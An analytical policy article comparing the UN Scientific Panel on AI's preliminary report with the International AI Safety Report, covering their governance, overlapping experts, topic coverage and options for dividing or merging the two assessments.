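### Does the UN expose the science to politics?

Governments can influence the UN Panel's report, but mostly before and after it is written. They vote on who joins the Panel, question its co-chairs and set the calendar for its annual report. Ressa admitted to the General Assembly that members had felt the influence of governments and of an industry-funded field, but said they had "held the line".

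The text gives her some support. It warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and it puts the United States and China at the centre of that concentration. Members from China, Russia and the United States all signed off on the text, though none had to endorse every sentence. Governments approving it line by line would probably have made such passages more cautious.

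The greater risk is to the UN Panel's mandate, because the Assembly can reconsider the Panel's terms of reference in its 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Developing countries could ask again for the channel they failed to get in 2025, and opponents of the Panel could try to weaken it. If the Report had merged into the Panel by then, its future would depend on the same negotiation. The Report also depends on a political decision now, since the UK could go back on its undertaking to the participating countries. But another government or institute could then take over the staffing without a vote of 193 states.

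### What consensus does to the findings

Forty people who have to agree will tend to leave out claims they disagree on. Ressa told reporters that the preliminary report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning the minimum that all the members agreed on.

Her description is slightly too strong. The members affirmed only broad agreement, not every finding, and Bengio told the Assembly that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to points with a "sufficient majority" behind them. A sceptical member may have let through a warning they consider exaggerated, so the report may go beyond what its least worried member fears. Negotiation can also remove reassuring claims, not just alarming ones.

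Losing information about disagreement matters more to a policymaker. Part of the UN Panel's task is to document where scientists disagree, but Tucker and colleagues argue that the preliminary report plays down these disagreements. They would prefer it to set out competing views and state how confident the members are in each. A dissent at the end of the report would show that one member objected, but not how opinion divides on a particular risk.

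An advantage of having one person in charge of the Report is that Bengio can describe a dispute without first negotiating the description with everyone involved. The Report's rules require it to explain where and why experts disagree. The drawback of having one person in charge is that readers depend on his judgment of which disputes deserve space. He is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety, so he has a professional stake in the subject.

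### One chair for two assessments

Others besides Bengio have worked on both texts. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, who sit on the UN Panel, were senior advisers to the Report's second edition. Balaraman Ravindran, another Panel member, appeared as India's nominee in the *International AI Safety Report*'s July 2025 list of advisers. Mila, which supplies part of the Report's secretariat, says it is involved in the UN Panel's work "at various levels".

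The UN Panel also relied on the Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks, as Ressa acknowledged to the Assembly. Both executive summaries describe the policymaker's problem as an "evidence dilemma". A government that finds the same warning in both documents should not treat one as independent confirmation of the other.

Bengio has the final say on the Safety Report, but he shares the chair of the UN Panel with Ressa, and most of the Panel's other members have no known role in the Report. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that he wrote his views into both. The two bodies also read much of the same research, so they would agree on many points under any chair. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel's preliminary report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They do not question those members'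 integrity, but without a published method for choosing topics, readers cannot tell whether the evidence or the membership explains the emphasis.

Sharing a chair makes it easier for the two bodies to divide the work, but it also puts Bengio on both sides of any decision about a merger. If the bodies stay separate, appointing a different chair for the Report's third edition would make any agreement between their findings more informative, but the Report would lose the scientist whose standing has helped hold it together.

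## What each report covers and whether two are needed

Two reports are easier to justify if they cover different subjects. Bengio tried to arrange this by narrowing the Report's second edition before the UN Panel had met. The Panel still wrote about many of the same risks, though more briefly and alongside subjects that the Report leaves out.

### The two publications

| | Report, second edition | UN Panel's preliminary report |
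|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Length | about 220 pages | 58 pages |
| Numbered references | 1,451 | 386 |
| AI covered | general-purpose | mainly general-purpose, some task-specific |
| Structure | three questions | seven domains |
| Benefits of AI | acknowledged | assessed |

Bengio and colleagues ask what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change, what risks arise at the frontier of its capabilities, and how well existing methods manage those risks. They divide the risks into eight subjects: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable systems, loss of control, effects on jobs, and effects on human autonomy. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered.

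The United Nations' preliminary report has a section for each of the UN Panel's seven working groups, so it covers health, education, agriculture, the environment and children's rights, which have no sections in the International AI Safety Report. On health, for example, the Panel describes a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". On education, it describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without AI, but underperformed when tested later. A tutoring system that gave only guided hints raised practice results by 127% and reduced the harm to later test results.

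The Panel lists 386 references, though it counts the Report twice and one study of medical translation three times. That is still a lot for three months' work.

Bengio and colleagues go furthest beyond the UN Panel in their coverage of biological and chemical weapons, to which they give seven pages. The Panel interprets its non-military remit as excluding biological and chemical misuse in the military domain. Misuse by terrorists or other private actors is still within its remit, but its preliminary report treats this mainly as a gap in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which an AI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and another which found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. They also explain why such results do not establish how much easier it has become to build a weapon.

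### AI and jobs in both reports

Both reports discuss employment and draw on similar kinds of research. The International AI Safety Report covers it in five pages, with more than 50 references. The UN Panel's main section on the economy is under two pages long and cites about 20 sources.

Bengio and colleagues report that national studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment. But several other studies found that employment has fallen since late 2022 among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Economists disagree about how AI will affect employment in the future, partly because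 they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people and whether new kinds of work will appear.

The UN Panel also contrasts American and Danish findings, but draws a different lesson. It cites a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations and near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions shape the effects of AI. Institutions may well do so, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The American figure covers only young workers, while the Panel does not limit the Danish result to them. The difference could therefore be between age groups rather than countries, especially since the Report cites an American study that also found no overall effect.

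The UN Panel covers the wider economy better. It shows how widely forecasts differ. One estimate puts AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The Panel warns that most evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live. It also warns that companies may exaggerate AI's role in layoffs.

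The Panel's text shows signs of haste. The chapter on the economy states that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary repeats the claim but gives the date as 1945 and omits that the figure is for the United States.

### The definition of AI

The UN Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that this wording leaves out the people who develop and train them. Salvaggio argues that official definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, have increasingly left people out since 2019, and expects policies that rely on the UN text to repeat the omission. In its chapter on information and democracy, the Panel names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm, which Salvaggio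 considers sensible but inconsistent with the definition.

"Erases" is too strong, because the Panel also writes that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. The complaint about the wording is still fair, because legislators can copy a definition without the pages around it. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining what general-purpose AI is and, in the next sentence, how developers create it.

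### Speed and overlap

The Report's team and the UN Panel have produced short papers at about the same pace. The team issued two Key Updates in autumn 2025, and the Panel issued two thematic briefs in autumn 2026. The first brief dealt with human control over AI agents, a core subject of the Report. The UN announced the brief in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

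The second brief was further from the subjects the Report covers. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel found that countries can use existing AI systems, adapt openly available models or build their own. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital data.

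Neither subject was among the examples of future briefs the Panel gave in July, which included the environment, child safety and financial markets. The Panel had not promised to keep to those examples, but its published plans are a poor guide to which subjects it will leave to the Report.

Timing also affects how current each report is. The International AI Safety Report uses evidence published before December 2025. The UN Panel's July report could include the effect of newer AI models on the search for software flaws. Mozilla, for example, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. On cyberattacks, a reader in the summer of 2026 would have found more depth in the Safety Report but newer evidence in the UN Panel's.

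### The UN's answer to the charge of duplication

In its preliminary report, the UN Panel calls other expert assessments valuable but limited by geography, sector or lack of continuity. It says its own position is distinct because the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, the Panel is the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly, and that mandate is scientific rather than political.

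The first reason concerns who should convene governments, and it would hold even if the two texts were identical. The second mainly shows that the Panel duplicates nothing else inside the UN, although it also points to a real advantage of the Panel, since nobody has guaranteed that the Report will continue. The last reason applies equally to the Report.

A better defence is that the Panel builds on the Report. It cites the second edition in at least seven places, on topics from AI's results in mathematics to the weakness of existing governance instruments. Some overlap is also useful because separate teams reading the same research can expose each other's mistakes, as the two accounts of employment show. This works only if neither team just adopts the other's conclusions.

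### The Carnegie and Oxford proposal

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) makes the fullest argument for two reports, though it predates the UN Panel. It draws on an expert workshop held in July 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The paper argues that no single institution could meet all the demands on such an assessment. Involving more governments builds political support but slows the work. Covering more subjects attracts more countries but makes the assessment less focused. Insisting on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest information, much of which AI companies hold. Two of the paper's 24 authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, later helped write the Report's second edition.

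Their solution had two tracks. The UN would run a broad process like the IPCC's, in which governments and scientists would work together over several years to produce reports on AI's benefits as well as its risks. A separate body would publish at least once a year on the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control its text, and governments would have only a small role, such as endorsing the list of questions. This second track would build on the UK-led report but add wider membership, a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate.

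Pouget and colleagues wanted the two tracks linked but not dependent on each other. The UN could sign a memorandum of understanding formally requesting the annual report as an input. The two bodies could also grant each other observer status, hold joint events and share advisers. The independent report should not have to wait for the UN, and the UN should not rely on it as the only source on advanced AI, because some governments might then feel excluded and reject the result. They also suggested using trusted intermediaries to collect and anonymise data from AI companies. The UK might have to continue in its role until a successor was ready.

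The General Assembly instead set up the UN Panel to report every year, without governments approving its text. This is closer to the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments can commission and review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had considered that model and thought it would suit AI less well. They warned that a purely scientific UN process might dilute the content on risks and still lack the political support that comes from involving governments.

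The first part of the warning has mostly not come true. Tucker and colleagues criticised the preliminary report for emphasising catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of dilution, though the report's thin treatment of biological misuse fits the warning better. The second part looks sounder, because no government has committed itself to the Panel's findings. But deeper government involvement would probably not have won over the United States, which objects to any UN role in AI.

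Events have also weakened the proposal's argument about speed. Pouget and colleagues expected a UN cycle of several years, which would have left a clear need for an annual report elsewhere. Their other arguments still apply. They doubted that the UN could match the technical depth of a dedicated body or the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute's staff, and the difference in length and detail between the two reports supports that doubt so far. They also wanted to keep political trouble in one process from damaging the other. Oweke starts from the same tension between political legitimacy and scientific credibility but looks for a solution within a single institution, which must balance the two or lose its authority.

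### The options

**Keeping both and dividing the work** would let governments retain the Report's detailed treatment of misuse and loss of control, and they would still have one assessment if the other lost its funding or mandate. However, some of the same specialists would write or review two texts, and officials would have to reconcile them. Pouget and colleagues support such a division, and the UK appears to as well, judging by its statements at the UN. A natural split would leave frontier capabilities, misuse and technical safeguards to the Report, and development, human rights and the environment to the Panel. So far, only the Report's side has made concessions.

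**Folding the Report into the UN Panel** would give governments one text with a standing mandate and an audience of all member states. The Report's subjects would also come under the ban on military matters and need sign-off by 40 people, and each would probably get shorter treatment. No government or organisation is known to advocate this option. Brazil's warning about fragmentation lends it some support, and Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led report would be the most viable choice if the world could have only one. They meant that as a fallback, and their view is little evidence on whether the world is limited to one.

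**The Report could become a technical input to the UN Panel.** It would stay independent, but the Panel would formally request each edition, as Pouget and colleagues suggested. The Panel could then spend less time on frontier risks, and the Report would reach more governments without adopting UN procedures. The timing could work, since an edition published in February would give the Panel about three months before a Dialogue in May. However, the Panel could repeat the Report's errors, and the UN's name would give them more weight. Governments outside the Report's Expert Advisory Panel might also object to a UN text based on a document they had no part in. There is no known formal agreement of this kind, although the Panel already uses the Report informally.

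One option is to house the report with another body. Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts in 2024. They used "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | uncertain | mixed | strong | weak |
| OECD | strong | mixed | mixed | mixed |
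| International Science Council | uncertain | strong | mixed | strong |

The network would keep the Report close to government specialists who test advanced models. Its "strong" rating for robustness depended on a small, friendly membership, and is much less convincing now that the United States has declined to back the second edition. The OECD publishes expert reports every year and supplied scenarios for that edition, but it generally works by consensus among its 38 member states, which include the United States but not China. The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, would avoid many of these problems, but it often raises money project by project.

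Pouget and colleagues put forward all three without choosing one. The UK mentioned the network in 2025 as a place to discuss the Report's future home, not as the host. No government is known to have proposed any of the three.

### Decisions due in 2027

The UN Panel's next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. It will be the Panel's first full report, written over many months instead of three. If the Panel's report matches the International AI Safety Report's depth on cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, a separate Report will be harder to justify. If the Panel again covers seven domains in about 40 pages, the Report will still offer governments a depth on these risks that they cannot get from the UN.

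The next AI summit is due in Geneva in 2027. A third edition of the International AI Safety Report in time for it would continue the series' pattern, though the UN Panel's report could be enough for governments. The summits are also less separate from the UN than they were. Xinhua reports that Barbados and the UN were to co-host a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026.

The General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, due the same year, could change the Panel. Governments could use the review to amend the Panel's terms of reference to include a formal request for the Report, or to propose a merger. If they agreed to a merger before the review, they would hand over the Report without knowing what kind of panel would receive it.
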